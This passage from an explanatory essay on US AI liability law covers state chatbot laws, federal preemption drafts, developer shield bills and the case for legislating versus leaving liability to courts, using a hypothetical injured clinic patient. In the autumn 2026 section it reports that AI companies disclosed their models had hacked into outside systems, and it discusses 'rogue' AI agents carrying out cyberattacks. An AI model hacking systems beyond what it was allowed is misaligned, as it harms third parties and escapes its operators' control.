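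Utah has had a similar rule since 2024, but only for breaches of its consumer protection laws. Emma's family is relying on California's companion chatbot law, which lets injured users sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That law applies to the operator of the chatbot service, so it may not cover a developer that only supplies the underlying model. Texas passed a broad AI law in 2025 but left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

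### Proposals to override state law

In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on the industry. States would remain free to enforce laws of general application, such as those against fraud. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so the patient's claim would probably survive. The White House also recommended that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If Congress enacted that and courts read "penalize" to include damages, suits such as the one over Suzanne Adams's killing could fail. The clinic's patient would be unaffected, since nobody used the app to commit a crime.

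The effect of such a law would depend heavily on its exact wording. In Riegel v Medtronic (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery, and the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked the patient's negligence claim. In Sprietsma v Mercury Marine (2002), a boat's propeller had struck and killed a woman. The federal statute overrode any state "law or regulation", but the same court let the state tort claim continue.

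Several drafts in Congress would override state law to some degree. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one of them, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would require audits and safety plans from the largest developers. Many observers think the bill is unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026).

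A draft called the Trump America AI Act would combine a duty of care for developers with limits on state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft's savings clause, which preserves general state law, may leave the states plenty of room. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a similar trade in September. Such a trade could leave the patient worse off than no federal law would if only the government could enforce the federal duty and the limits on states covered tort claims.

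### Proposals to shield developers

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, uses its product to serve a client, provided the developer has first published certain information about the model. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the bill would block state claims over errors in that setting, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside the professional's work. If the surgeon had typed the question about the swollen calf, the patient could lose the claim against the developer. But the app answered the patient directly, so the protection should not apply, although a developer might argue that the clinic's doctors were using the app to provide their care.

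In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a 2026 bill to protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people. One patient's blood clot would fall far below that threshold. Developers would have to publish safety reports and would lose the protection if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. An early version of California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have given developers certified by an independent body a defense against claims for more ordinary injuries.

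ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) explains that this kind of bargain may make companies more open about their safety practices, because they would no longer fear lawsuits. That openness would help plaintiffs and regulators, who know little about how developers test their models. But the injured person loses a claim, and gets nothing in return if the audit missed the fault.

### The push for liability in autumn 2026

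Pressure to hold developers liable grew after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that AI systems are products and that people who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would impose criminal penalties for hacking.

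Recklessness is harder to prove than carelessness, so that test would help plaintiffs less than negligence law already does. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the test as whether a developer put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. Under either test, the bill concerns hacking and would not help the clinic's patient.

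Trahan's October 2026 draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, would make developers responsible for harm their AI agents cause, even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. An app that only answers questions might not count as an agent, so this bill might not cover the patient either.

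The Trump administration also says it favors liability, though mainly as a substitute for regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with a broad override of state law, because most existing liability law is state law.

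### Whether to legislate or leave it to the courts

The best argument for legislating is that negligence law gives nothing to someone harmed by a careful developer. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises this problem for AI agents that pose a risk to third parties even when reasonable care is taken. The law professor Gabriel Weil has pointed out that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds that plaintiffs must prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. A field this new may have few such precautions.

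Supporters of the courts can reply that much of this concerns hacking laws that require proof of intent, which negligence does not. Congress could close that gap with a short amendment. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, proposed one at the September hearing that would let people harmed by an AI agent's cyberattack sue under the main federal hacking law. But negligence does not help a person injured by a careful developer's model, and a trial judge is unlikely to create strict liability for AI without a statute or a higher court's ruling.

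Ohm also made the best argument for relying on the courts, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. MacPherson is evidence for his view, since Cardozo's court did not wait for the legislature, although Chief Judge Bartlett wanted it to. Judges can also correct their mistakes one case at a time, whereas an unclear phrase such as "time of sale or distribution" may stay in a statute for decades.

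But courts need cases that reach judgment to develop the law. New York took sixteen years to confirm that the MacPherson rule covered component makers. Garcia settled after a ruling on the allegations alone, and AI companies can afford to settle the claims they expect to lose and appeal the ones they expect to win. Appeal courts would then make the law mostly from cases that developers chose to fight. Ohm seems to see the limits of waiting for the courts too, since he also urged Congress to impose strict liability for deaths and serious injuries linked to AI cyberattacks.

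Republican senators at the hearing, including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, worried more about falling behind China. Liability raises developers' costs, but the AI LEAD Act would also apply to foreign developers and require them to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. An American company would therefore face the same rules as a Chinese rival when selling to American clinics, though not when competing abroad.

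A narrower statute would avoid some of the risk on both sides. Congress could treat each new version of a hosted model as a new distribution and require developers to keep old versions for a few years. The patient could then identify and test the model that answered on 10 March, and state courts could still decide what the developer owed.
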